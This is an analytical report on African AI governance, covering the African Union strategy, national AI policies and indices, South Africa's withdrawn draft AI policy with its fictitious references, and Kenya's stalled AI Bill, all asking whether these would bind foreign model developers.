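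The strategy's fifteen action areas include adopting technical standards for safe and secure AI across the continent, but the safety chapter doesn't name a standard or a body that would write one. Standards also have little force until a law or contract requires companies to meet them. The strategy comes closest to enforcement when it proposes to help member states set up independent institutions that would oversee the use of AI, "enforce compliance with standards as they emerge" and give people a remedy for violations. Once a national law created such an institution and there were standards to enforce, it could act against a local deployer wherever the model was made.

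The last two tools, a centre of excellence and an annual conference on AI safety and security, would produce knowledge. The centre would analyse risks to digital life, political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure. It could study a foreign model through the same paid access as any customer, but it would need the developer's consent to test a closed model before release or to see records of misuse. The conference would bring together governments, companies and international organisations. A developer might use it to share test results or to promote its products.

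### What the Union has done so far

The plan runs from 2025 to 2030. In the first phase, 2025 and 2026, the Union was to begin all the activities, with an emphasis on governance frameworks, national strategies and fundraising. It was also to create an advisory board and designate centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027, and work on the core projects starts in 2028, when a model that a ministry buys today will probably be obsolete.

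Much of the visible follow-up has come from the Union's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa, traces the Council's decisions. In June 2024, a month before the ministers adopted the strategy, the Council asked for an advisory group and a study of AI's effects on peace, security and democracy. In March 2025 it called for an African Charter on AI and a Common African Position on AI, an agreed stance for international talks.

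In its *Communiqué* (2026), adopted on 16 April, the African Union Peace and Security Council asked the Commission to speed up both the study and the common position, 22 months after it had first requested the study. It also asked for faster work on an African Fund for AI, which would pay for infrastructure and start-ups. The earlier call for a charter had become a call for the "progressive development" of governance "frameworks/charter", which does not commit anyone to a text or a date.

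| Planned in the strategy | Nearest equivalent found by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Expert group on AI, peace and security | An Advisory Group, which the Commission set up in March 2025 |
| Advisory board on AI for the Union and its members | The same Advisory Group covers part of this work |
| Centre of excellence on AI safety and security | An instruction to the Commission, in April 2026, to "explore" a general AI centre |
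| Annual conference on AI safety and security | A decision in February 2026 to hold an annual AI for Africa Conference |
| Ethics board, procurement standards and public registers | None in Amani Africa's account of the Union's decisions up to April 2026 |

Officials may be drafting some of the missing items, though they have not yet reached a decision. Still, the names of two of the institutions no longer include "safety". The centre the Council envisages would do research, coordinate policy, train officials and help bring AI into the Union's peace and security work. The AI for Africa Conference grew out of South Africa's G20 presidency and first met in Cape Town in September 2025. Either could start testing foreign models, but neither has been described as having that purpose.

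The Advisory Group is the most concrete result. According to TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI*, its nine members will help the Commission assess what AI means for stability, democracy and development, and look at ways to use AI in elections and peace-building. Amani Africa reports that the group met in Nairobi in December 2025 to discuss its plans and the common position. The Council has asked for regular reports on emerging risks. In 2025 it also suggested an "AU Watch Center" to follow AI developments worldwide. Such a center would be well placed to study imported models, but the April communiqué does not mention it.

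The Union is also preparing to use AI itself. At a workshop in Kigali in November 2025, the Union and Africa's regional blocs adopted a roadmap for using AI in their early warning work, which tries to detect conflicts before they break out. In April the African Union Peace and Security Council asked the Commission to add AI tools to the continental early warning system for data analysis, risk mapping and prediction. The strategy raises concerns about a similar use, in which a false forecast of war makes war more likely. The Council's communiqué asks for "due consideration to ethical governance and capacity constraints" but does not require the tools to be tested before use. As the deployer, the Union could require such tests without waiting for any parliament to legislate.

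The Commission could also ask more of the companies it works with, for example by requesting safety results in African languages through its partnership with Google. The two signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2026, guided by the continental strategy. The African Union (2026) presents the agreement as a step towards "sovereign digital capacity" and puts AI, digital and cloud infrastructure first among its priorities.

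The April communiqué calls for disclosure once, when it backs industrial policies that promote local data storage, technology transfer and "disclosure of source code". These policies aim to help Africa catch up technologically, and source code would be of limited use for assessing safety. A language model's behaviour comes mainly from its trained parameters, and the code that runs them reveals little about how the model will answer a question in Hausa. A tester would learn more from access to the model or from the developer's test records.

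Ministers seem to find the pace too slow. At a meeting in Gabon in October 2026, they called for faster investment in digital strategies, according to Channel Africa's *AU ICT Ministers call for accelerated digital investment in Gabon*. *África demanda acelerar implementación de compromisos digitales* ("Africa demands faster implementation of digital commitments") (Romero Rams, 2026) adds that they urged faster action on existing continental commitments. The Union also wants countries to include AI-driven threats and online abuse in their plans on women, peace and security, as *African Union Calls for AI Threats and Online Abuse of Women* (Whitehead, 2026) reports.

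Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, credit the Council with a more sober view of AI than it held in 2024. Their main institutional concern is that several parts of the Union now run their own AI initiatives, and they want one framework for all of them. They also want the Council to give more attention to autonomous weapons, the energy and water that data centres consume, job losses, and surveillance. Their list does not include the testing of foreign models either. So far, African debate about AI and security has focused much more on what people and governments do with AI than on how to check the underlying model.

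### Treaties, resolutions and drafts

Several other instruments bear on imported AI, though most of them deal with data or human rights and only touch on the models.

| Instrument | Legal force | Bearing on an imported frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Malabo Convention | Treaty; binds the states that have ratified it | Security of systems and protection of personal data |
| AU Data Policy Framework | Guidance to governments | How countries govern and share data |
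| Resolution 473 of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights | Not binding in itself; draws on the African Charter, a treaty | Human rights and human control wherever AI is in use |
| Africa Declaration on AI | Political statement | Shared aims; no duties for developers |
| East African Community AI strategy | Draft | None yet |

The Malabo Convention, the Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, fits the strategy's narrow definition of safety. In a country that has ratified it, a patient's details are still personal data when a triage assistant sends them to a server abroad, but the treaty does not cover whether the model ranks the patient correctly. The treaty also places its obligations on states, so they would normally apply to companies only through national law. Dersso and Habu nevertheless urge the Council to explore how ratifying states' commitments could strengthen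 AI governance. Using these existing commitments would at least spare the Union a new negotiation. The Union adopted the convention in 2014, but it took effect only in June 2023. If an African Charter on AI were agreed in 2027 and took as long, it would not bind its first states until 2036.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted Resolution 473 in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. According to the African Union's summary, the resolution calls on states to make sure that the development and use of AI respect the African Charter, the continent's human rights treaty. Because it covers use, it also applies to imported systems, but it is addressed to states. If police relied on a foreign facial recognition system and arrested the wrong person, a complaint under the Charter would be against the government, not the developer.

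The resolution also calls on states to maintain human control over AI and to make this a human rights principle. For the clinic in Kisumu, that might mean the nurse always makes the final decision. But a nurse who can't tell when the model has misread a Swahili note has only formal control, so the principle would have little effect without evidence about the model's errors. The Commission has committed to studying what standards are needed.

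Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, reads the strategy together with the Malabo Convention, the Data Policy Framework and the same commission's principles on freedom of expression. On this reading, they are useful partly because they help African governments agree on priorities before international negotiations reach their final stages. That is a fairer standard for a strategy than whether it can impose fines on companies such as OpenAI. It also makes timing important. The Peace and Security Council was still asking for its draft common position less than three months before the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

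The Africa Declaration on AI came out of a summit in Kigali in April 2025. It supported an Africa AI Council to coordinate work across the continent, but neither the declaration nor the council gives anyone legal power over a foreign developer.

The regional blocs' work has mostly been preparatory. The continental strategy describes their digital plans as focused on infrastructure, skills and regulation, and experts from the West African bloc ECOWAS and the southern African bloc SADC helped to prepare that strategy. In 2022 seven southern African countries agreed the Windhoek Statement at a UNESCO forum. It makes recommendations on data, education and governance but is not SADC law. The East African Community, to which Kenya belongs, is further along with its own AI strategy. A draft was before ministers in November 2026, according to *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*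 (Whitehead, 2026). Even if ministers adopt it, it will place no duties on the clinic's software supplier.

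## What do national AI strategies and policies say about the safety of foreign models?

The African Union left its member states to turn the continental strategy into national policy. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) assessed twenty African countries in October 2025 and found that more than half had published or drafted a national AI strategy, but only a fraction had backed it with a budget, laws or a system for monitoring progress.

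Like the continental strategy, these documents do not bind companies. They give some idea of whether officials recognize that the models in their plans come from abroad and were tested by others.

### Eleven countries out of 41

Segun and colleagues report activity on AI safety in 11 of 41 African countries, or 26.8%. The number comes from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, for which researchers surveyed 19 topics in 138 countries. On the topic "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability", Africa had the lowest average score of any region.

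A country counted among the 11 if researchers found a government framework on the topic, a government action, or an initiative by someone outside government. A country could therefore qualify without its government doing anything, and without evidence that anyone had tested a model. Even by this low standard, researchers found no evidence for 30 countries.

Kenya was the only country with evidence of all three kinds. Its government framework, the Kenya Digital Masterplan, states that before AI systems are widely used, there must be assurance that they work safely, securely and in a controlled, well-understood way. That would cover the triage assistant in Kisumu, whichever company trained the model. But the passage is about the need for a future national AI plan, and it also calls for more research into making AI dependable.

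The data behind the 26.8% figure are also three years old. Researchers collected them between November 2021 and November 2023, and ChatGPT was released halfway through that period. The data therefore exclude South Africa's August 2024 policy framework, in which the government called for cybersecurity protocols and ways to identify AI risks.

A second edition of the index came out in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. It covers 135 countries, 39 of them African, with data from November 2023 to September 2025. The publisher's press release, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* (Global Center on AI Governance), gives no figure to replace the 26.8%.

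Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026), the closest thing to an update, lists five African countries that recently adopted new measures on AI safety: Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria. These can't be added to the earlier 11 to make 16 out of 39, because the 11 include work by private groups and the five were counted for adopting new measures. Morocco probably also appears in both counts, since Segun and colleagues already single it out for its work on safety.

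The second edition is more useful on how much of this policy has legal force. Researchers found 170 cases in which an African country had a framework on one of the index's topics, and 21% of those were legally enforceable. Le360 reports that fully binding frameworks cover only 4.68% of the African indicators and that 79.5% have no specific regulation. These figures roughly agree. About a fifth of the possible combinations of country and topic have a framework, and about a fifth of those frameworks are binding, which comes to around 4% of the total.

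African governments have written most about the ethics and sustainability of AI, but they have implemented only about 20% of those frameworks, compared with 66% of those on labour and skills. This is presumably because it is easier to start a training course than to set up an office that inspects algorithms.

Only 47 of the 135 countries studied worldwide have a framework on cultural and linguistic diversity in AI, and few require developers to train on diverse data or adapt their systems to local conditions. So in most of the 135 countries, a foreign company can probably sell a model that works badly in the buyer's language without breaking any AI rule. Slightly more governments (52) run their own language projects.

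Nigeria has the highest score in Africa on the index, at 46 out of 100, compared with an African average of 22 and a world average of 35. That rank is weak evidence about model safety. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* attributes it to Nigeria's work on AI literacy and children's rights. Kenya and Ghana also score above the world average, and both are among the three African countries where the index documents uses of AI that it classifies as an unacceptable risk.

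### Thirteen strategies and 35 speeches

An index can record that a document mentions safety without showing what its writers meant by the word. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) studied AI strategies and policy frameworks from 13 countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten governments and the Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They read each text in full and rated it by hand, because the texts were too few and too varied in length, language and type to sort by topic with software.

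Iluobe and Selvan distinguish proximate safety from structural safety. Proximate safety concerns harm from systems already in use, such as disinformation, biased decisions, surveillance and cybercrime. Structural safety concerns slower and larger changes, in which a few companies or states gain too much power, people lose oversight of AI, or advanced systems pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. If the assistant in Kisumu misreads a nurse's note, that is a proximate problem. It would be a structural problem, and one Kenya's parliament couldn't solve alone, if all of Kenya's clinics came to depend on a company that can change or withdraw the model at will.

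They also rated each strategy's tone. An "enthusiastic" strategy presents AI as an opportunity, an "instrumental" one as a development tool that needs managing, and a "cautious" one as a field that calls for restraint.

| Country | Tone of strategy | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Cautious | High | High |
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Medium |
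| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Medium-high |
| Zambia | Instrumental | Low | Low |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Low |
| Egypt | Enthusiastic | Low | Not rated |
| Senegal | Enthusiastic | Low | Not rated |
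| Benin | Instrumental | Low | Not rated |
| Mauritania | Instrumental | Low | Not rated |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high |

Iluobe and Selvan also rated every strategy high for its emphasis on development, and every one except Mauritania's "substantive" for institutional detail. They rated Uganda, for which they had statements but no strategy, low on safety.

When governments do address safety, they mostly discuss disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job losses. Iluobe and Selvan found little in either set of documents on concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology or the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems. This is their main result, and it is consistent with the African Union's strategy.

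Iluobe and Selvan go further in their conclusion, writing that structural risks are "seemingly given no attention at all", but their own evidence doesn't support that. Kenya's strategy lists data colonialism (roughly, foreign companies profiting from a country's data) and the power of large platforms as problems for government. Iluobe and Selvan count these as proximate concerns, but a few companies holding power over a whole country is close to their definition of a structural one. The wording in their findings, "little attention", is better supported.

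Nine countries have ratings for both their policy documents and their leaders' speeches. In four of them (Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia), leaders gave safety less weight in speeches than their governments had in policy documents. Only South Africa's leaders gave it more. The gap is widest in Ethiopia, where Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". Some of this difference must come from the occasion, since a minister opening an investment conference has little reason to discuss risks. But Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies tend to promise more than a government can soon deliver, so the speeches may be a better guide to what ministers care about.

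#### How far to trust the ratings

The essay is inconsistent in places. Its introduction mentions twelve national strategies, but the method section and the table have thirteen. The text groups Ethiopia with Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal as countries that focus on adoption, but the table gives Ethiopia's strategy the same safety rating as Kenya's. South Africa is among the more safety-minded countries in the text but ranks below Ethiopia in the table. The text describes Nigeria as "intermediate", but in the table its strategy shares the top rating with Morocco's.

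Most of these mismatches disappear if the text refers to the speech ratings, which are low for Ethiopia, medium for Nigeria and medium-high for South Africa. But Senegal has no speech rating, so Iluobe and Selvan seem to have mixed the two sets of ratings.

They also don't specify whether they rated South Africa's draft policy or its 2024 framework. They used texts that were public in mid-2026, and the government had withdrawn the draft by then.

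A bigger problem for anyone interested in frontier models is that the safety rating reflects how prominent ethics, governance and risk management are in a document, according to the notes to the table. A strategy could be rated "high" for long passages on privacy and bias without mentioning GPT or Qwen. Iluobe and Selvan also give no cut-off between "medium" and "medium-high", and no figure for how often two readers agreed, so a difference of one step means little.

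Language may have affected the ratings. Five of the six countries with low-rated strategies have French or Arabic as an official language, and the sixth, Zambia, is English-speaking. The difference could be real, and Morocco's high rating counts against a simple explanation by language. But Iluobe and Selvan left out some statements because of translation problems, so it would be worth having a French speaker and an Arabic speaker check the low ratings.

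None of this weakens the main result much. Even the highest-rated strategies deal mostly with near-term harms, so the result holds whether Ethiopia deserves a "low" or a "medium-high". The sample also overrepresents governments that have written about AI, and Iluobe and Selvan reasonably expect the rest of the continent to have done less.

### Six questions for seven governments

For the clinic in Kisumu, a government's rating matters less than whether its strategy would lead anyone to check the model. That depends on six things: whether the strategy covers frontier or general-purpose models, whether it covers foreign developers, whether it requires an evaluation before public use, whether it names a body to do the evaluation, whether it provides for reports when something goes wrong, and whether it includes funding and dates.

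The table compares seven countries' policies using what Segun and colleagues, Iluobe and Selvan, and Onunwa and Shehu report about them. A dash means that none of these three sources describes such a provision, though the policy document may still contain one.

| Country | Frontier models | Foreign developers | Evaluation before public use | Evaluating body | Incident reports | Money and dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
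| Kenya | Little attention | Data colonialism and platform power listed as problems | An aim in the Digital Masterplan | – | – | $1.1 billion budget |
| Nigeria | Little attention | – | A risk assessment framework | – | – | – |
| Rwanda | Little attention | – | Buying guidelines proposed | – | – | – |
| Ghana | Little attention | – | A general aim of safe and reliable AI | – | – | – |
| Egypt | Little attention | – | – | Strong AI institutions, but no known testing role | – | – |
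| Morocco | Stresses the risks of advanced AI | – | "Human Rights by Design" | A human rights committee, with no known testing role | – | – |
| Senegal | Little attention | – | – | – | – | – |

The last column probably understates what the documents contain. Iluobe and Selvan rated all seven strategies "substantive" for institutional detail, which covers plans for implementation and monitoring, so several may well have timetables. But a timetable for building data centres or training programmers wouldn't help the clinic.

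**Kenya** addresses more of the relevant issues than most countries, but in separate documents. The Digital Masterplan calls for assurance before broad use, while the AI strategy raises concerns about platform power. Onunwa and Shehu rank Kenya just behind Egypt and Ethiopia, partly because of its $1.1 billion budget, but they link that budget to foreign investment, not testing.

Testing would take very little of that money. Expert grading cost $9.17 per assessment in the Rwandan study. At that rate, grading 500 answers from the Kisumu assistant would cost about $4,600, less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the budget. Writing good questions, finding graders who speak Dholuo and repeating the test each time the developer changed the model would add to the cost, but money is unlikely to be the obstacle.

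**Nigeria's** strategy includes a formal framework for assessing risks and sorting them into categories. This is the most developed tool in the table, and the government could apply it to a system built on any model. However, sorting systems by use alone would miss differences in quality between models. The small and large models in the Hausa medical study would all fall under "medical advice", although some gave much better answers than others. The framework would help only if the assessor then tested the particular model in Hausa.

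*Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026) describes the country's wider approach as a mix of strategy documents, general laws and sector rules, with no separate AI law as of August 2026.

Rwanda's National AI Policy states that AI needs ethical and safety precautions so that it benefits citizens and doesn't harm them. It also suggests guidelines for government purchasing. But the Gates Foundation and OpenAI plan to bring AI tools to Rwandan clinics, and if a donor supplies a tool, the ministry may not be buying anything, so the guidelines might not apply. Guidelines that also covered gifts and pilot projects would avoid this problem.

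Ghana's place in the first index was based on a framework that the government was still preparing in 2023, which aimed to make AI safe, reliable and accurate. Its strategy is now rated medium-high for safety. The surveys do not describe any requirement in the strategy for developers to tell the government about misuse such as the ChatGPT campaign around the presidential election.

Egypt and Senegal have the same low safety rating, but Egypt has offices that could evaluate imported models if they were given the job. It shares the top score in Onunwa and Shehu's ranking because of its strong institutions and visible pilot projects, and it comes second in Africa in the new global index. Senegal treats AI as part of its wider development plan, and the surveys report no safety provisions there.

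Iluobe and Selvan found that **Morocco** had done more than any other African country to stress the risks of advanced AI systems, both in its policy framework and in public statements. It was also the only government whose statements did not put a high emphasis on development. Segun and colleagues trace some of this work to the National Human Rights Council, which launched the Rabat Declaration and published a report on AI and digital citizenship. The council recommended "Human Rights by Design", meaning that AI systems should protect people's rights from the start. A scientific committee is to help carry out the council's recommendations.

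That principle is applied late when a model is imported, because a company in California or Hangzhou has chosen the training data and decided what the model should refuse before a Moroccan bank or hospital sees it.

None of the national strategies and policies in the table covers incident reporting, which may be the most serious gap. A national government could start a register of incidents, like the one the African Union has proposed, without help from developers.

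### South Africa's sixteen-day draft

For a little over two weeks in April 2026, South Africa had a draft policy with a much fuller set of institutions than the surveys report for any of the seven countries above. The cabinet approved the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' 86-page *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) for public comment in late March. The government published it on 10 April, with comments due by 10 June.

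The department called the draft "a work-in-progress" and "a point of departure", in a passage quoted in UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). The law firm Fasken (2026) expected a final policy by March 2027, the end of the 2026/27 financial year, followed by plans for each sector and supporting regulation from 2027/28.

South Africa's draft AI policy covered foreign models, at least on paper. It applied to all developers, deployers and users of AI systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Communications and Digital Technologies opened consultation*. CADE's *South Africa proposes AI policy with new oversight bodies and investment measures* notes that the draft also raised concerns about reliance on foreign technology. Because it was a policy and not a law, the draft mattered mainly as an indication of what later laws might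 contain.

The draft proposed seven new institutions: a national AI commission or office, an ethics board, a regulatory authority, an ombudsperson, a National AI Safety Institute, a monitoring centre that would use AI, and an insurance fund. Tech Labari points out that the draft gave none of them a budget line.

Despite its name, the safety institute might not have been the body that mattered most for the safety of imported models. Polity (2026), a South African policy news site, describes the institute's job as working with international bodies and producing safety guidelines. On that description, it would mainly have given advice rather than tested models. It could have passed on what foreign institutes had learned about GPT or Qwen, but testing how those models behave in isiZulu would have required staff, computing power and a mandate.

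The regulatory authority would have had stronger powers. It was to monitor compliance, carry out audits, issue certificates and assess the effects of AI on human rights and gender. If a later law had barred clinics from using uncertified triage software, the foreign developer would still have been outside the regulator's reach, but the South African firm selling the product would have needed a certificate and would have had to get evidence about the model. Without such a law, certificates would have been optional, and a firm with a weak product could have chosen not to apply for one.

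The ombudsperson would have let people challenge a decision made with AI, such as a refused loan. Here too, people would in practice have complained about the bank, which is easier to find than the company that trained its model.

The most unusual proposal was the insurance fund, which was based on the Road Accident Fund, a public body that compensates people hurt on South Africa's roads. It would have paid people or organisations harmed by AI when it was hard to work out who was liable. This suits imported systems well, because a family whose child was harmed would not have to prove whether the fault lay with a model in the United States, a software firm in Johannesburg or a poor connection. But compensation alone would not prevent further harm. To do that, the fund would have had to charge users of riskier systems more, which would have required someone to measure the risk.

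#### The missing sources

On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft after readers found that some of the works in its reference list did not exist and an internal inquiry confirmed it. Malatsi said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" because it had damaged the draft's credibility (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious. The cabinet approved the withdrawal on 5 June (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026).

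The minister's formal reason was therefore the false sources, not the use of AI. In the press, however, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) blames the affair on somebody using AI to draft the policy. This is the most likely explanation, since language models are known to invent plausible references. The title of *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) quotes Malatsi's own account of the failure.

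If a chatbot did write those references, the department was its deployer, and the case is a small example of the problem the policy was meant to address. People were formally in charge at every stage, from the officials who wrote the draft to the cabinet that approved it, yet the false references still reached the official gazette. A safety test in California could not have shown whether an official in Pretoria would look up the sources. Requiring someone to open every cited work before publication would have caught the error, and it would have taken a junior official a few days.

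The affair weakened the evidence for the proposed regulator and safety institute, because readers could no longer tell which of the draft's claims rested on real research. It doesn't make either proposal a bad idea. Nor does it show that imported models are less safe in Africa than elsewhere, since chatbots invent references for users in every country and the draft was in English, the language in which models usually do best.

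#### The position in December 2026

The withdrawal ended the public consultation 45 days early and left South Africa without a policy to revise. In August, the World Bank's map of economies with a national AI strategy did not include the country (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*).

*South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that the new draft policy is due before the cabinet by March 2027, months later than the government had promised, and that the public will be able to comment only after that. The old timetable would have produced a final policy in March 2027. If consultation and revision take as long as the department first allowed, the final version would come in early 2028, and supporting regulation after that.

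It is also unclear whether the safety institute will survive. When the cabinet approved the withdrawal, it said the rework was meant to produce a policy that meets its goals and sets national standards for the ethical use of AI. A draft could fit that description with or without an institute.

Whitehead (2026) sees a benefit in the delay and argues, in *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules*, for putting rules into the new policy from the beginning instead of adding them afterwards. Members of parliament have struggled to learn what the rules might be. In November, the officials rewriting the policy told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The committee was meanwhile considering a proposal for a separate AI Act.

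## Would the draft AI laws bind a foreign model developer?

None of the nine African countries that Buza and Taha compare had a comprehensive AI law by July 2026, but Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco had bills before their legislatures and Ghana had a draft. If Kenya's bill became law as it stands, most of the obligations would fall on local companies, such as the Nairobi firm that sells the triage assistant. The US company that trained the model would have very few safety obligations. Of the drafts, a Nigerian bill is aimed most directly at foreign companies, but it is mainly about data and money.

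### Kenya's bill is stuck in the Senate

Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), the bill appeared on 19 February and had its first reading on 2 April, and a Senate committee had until 2 May to report on it. In August, Mzalendo's bill-tracking page, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), still listed the bill as awaiting a second reading, with no recorded vote.

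The committee has since opposed the bill. In October, Ngugi (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that the committee thought the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that AI legislation wait for a national policy. Work on that policy began in November 2025, according to CIPIT's *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya's Evolving AI Governance Ecosystem*, a commentary from Strathmore University, and the draft was out for public consultation in July 2026.

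The recommendation is not a vote, so the bill has not formally failed. Even if senators revived it, the National Assembly would also have to consider it because it concerns county governments, as the law firm Bowmans explains in Afriwise's *Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*. The bill binds nobody for now, but its wording is worth studying because a later Kenyan bill may well reuse it.

### Is the US company a "provider"?

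Kenya's bill has no clause on whether it applies to companies outside the country, so whether it would bind a foreign developer depends largely on its definitions. Oraro's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a Kenyan law firm's commentary on the operative clauses, reprints these definitions in full. A provider is a person or company that "develops an artificial intelligence system or has it developed" and puts it on the market or into service "under their own name or trademark". A deployer is a person or company that puts a system into service or uses it under its own authority. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers.

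The Nairobi firm is a provider under this definition because it sells the triage assistant under its own name, and the clinic is a deployer. The US company also seems to be a provider, because it sells access to its model under its own name and the bill's definition of AI is broad enough to include a model accessed through an API. Neither definition mentions Kenya.

Lawyers disagree about whether the bill would bind foreign developers. Bowmans expects it to cover every company that builds or uses AI systems in Kenya, including foreign ones. Latif (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing paper from the University of Nairobi, concludes that a foreign model developer would have no duties under the bill. In Latif's example, a Kenyan hospital uses a diagnostic tool whose model came from the United States, was fine-tuned in Ireland and reaches Kenya through a Dutch-registered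 cloud company. If the tool's error injures a patient, the bill makes the Kenyan company that supplied the tool liable, but not the model's developer.

Latif argues that the definitions assume some presence in Kenya, but they contain no such limit. The enforcement powers support the argument better. The regulator could enter premises, demand documents and summon witnesses, all of which require somebody within reach. A US company without a Kenyan office could ignore a summons. Such a developer would most likely fall within the wording of some clauses but outside the regulator's practical reach. A foreign company with staff or assets in Nairobi would have more reason to comply than one that only sells API access online.

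### Which duties depend on risk

The bill classes AI systems as posing unacceptable, high, moderate or negligible risk. It bans those with "unacceptable" risk, which it describes only as posing severe threats. High-risk systems are those used in critical sectors, and the bill names healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. An AI commissioner would classify systems, and a cabinet secretary would set the detailed categories by regulation.

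CIPIT objects that the bill gives no clear criteria for this sorting, and Bowmans argues that whole sectors are too broad a category. Both are right, but the triage assistant is easy to classify because it is plainly a healthcare system. The general-purpose model underneath is harder to classify because it has no sector until somebody builds it into a product, and the same model may rank patients in Kisumu and suggest recipes in Mombasa. The high-risk duties therefore fit the assistant much better than the model.

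Clause 26 would require a provider or deployer of a high-risk system, before deployment, to assess its risks and its effects on human rights and to take measures to reduce the risks, including human oversight. The system would have to be accurate, robust, secure and compliant with data protection law, and its decisions would have to be traceable and explainable. The provider or deployer would also have to keep records of inputs, training datasets, outputs and performance for at least five years.

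Parliament's digest describes these duties as applying to providers *and* deployers, but the "or" in the clause could also mean that only one of them has to comply. In that case, the clinic and the Nairobi firm might each assume that the other had done the assessment.

Clause 28 is broader and would require every provider and deployer, at any level of risk, to tell users and affected people what the system is for, what its limitations are, how far its outputs are automated and what has been done about bias. The duty would apply to the US company if it is a provider at all. A general warning that the model makes mistakes might satisfy the clause, since it does not require test results or separate information on Swahili.

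The same clause would require providers of high-risk systems, but not deployers, to send the commissioner an annual compliance report. The public could see the parts that are not confidential. Latif treats the Nairobi technology company in the hospital example as a deployer, but a company that sells a product under its own name better fits the definition of a provider, so the firm would have to file the report.

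A third part of clause 28 mistakenly requires a "user" to offer people human review and a chance to contest automated decisions that seriously affect them. The bill defines a user as anyone who interacts with a system or is affected by it, so a literal reading would require the mother of the feverish child to offer these safeguards to her own child. The drafters presumably meant the deployer.

Clause 33 could also apply to a general-purpose developer. It would require the provider or deployer of any system likely to affect employment to assess the job losses the system might cause and take steps such as retraining. ChatGPT fits that description better than a triage tool in a clinic with a single nurse does. The two clauses that best fit a frontier developer concern disclosure and jobs, and neither would require it to test its model.

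### The commissioner and the fines

The regulator would be an independent Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. It could audit systems, monitor their performance after release, investigate complaints, order companies to comply and impose administrative fines under later regulations. It would also keep a public register of high-risk systems. Nobody would have to report a dangerous failure when it happened, so the commissioner might first learn of the Kisumu case from a complaint or the firm's next annual report.

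The office would be short of money because, as Latif points out, it would depend on parliamentary allocations and donations while checking AI across the whole economy. The commissioner could delegate powers to existing regulators, which might help with medical tools, but the bill does not specify who would take charge if two regulators disagreed.

| Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Deploying or operating a banned system | 5 million shillings, two years in prison, or both |
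| Deploying a high-risk system without the required risk assessment or safeguards | The same |
| Failing to assess the effect on jobs | The same |
| Breaking the disclosure and reporting rules in clause 28 | 1 million shillings, six months in prison, or both |
| Obstructing the commissioner or failing to submit required reports | The same |

The higher fine is roughly $39,000 and the lower one $7,800, at about 129 shillings to the dollar. Company directors could also be guilty if they knew of an offence and did not take proper care to prevent it. Ngugi reports that the bill contained fines based on turnover and a separate AI Authority, but neither appears in the clauses that Oraro reprints. Regulations might still tie administrative fines to turnover.

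Oraro considers the penalties reasonable and proportionate, whereas the Senate committee found them excessive. Each view makes sense for some companies. A local firm facing a $39,000 fine would have good reason to spend about $4,600 on expert grading of 500 answers. A frontier developer would hardly notice either sum. Deploying a high-risk system without an assessment is the offence most clearly connected to safety, but it is also the one least likely to apply to a frontier developer, because it concerns *deployment*.

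The penalty clause attaches the fines to offences under clause 34, but the offences are in clause 35. The offence about jobs likewise refers to clause 32 instead of clause 33. Somebody apparently added a clause without correcting the later references. Parliament could easily fix these errors, but if it didn't, a defence lawyer would raise them.

### What the Nairobi firm could not supply

If the bill had passed and the commissioner's inspectors had come to Nairobi after the assistant ranked the child with malaria too low, the duties would have divided roughly as follows.

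| Duty | Clinic | Nairobi firm | US developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks and human rights before use | Yes, unless the firm's assessment is enough | Yes | Probably not |
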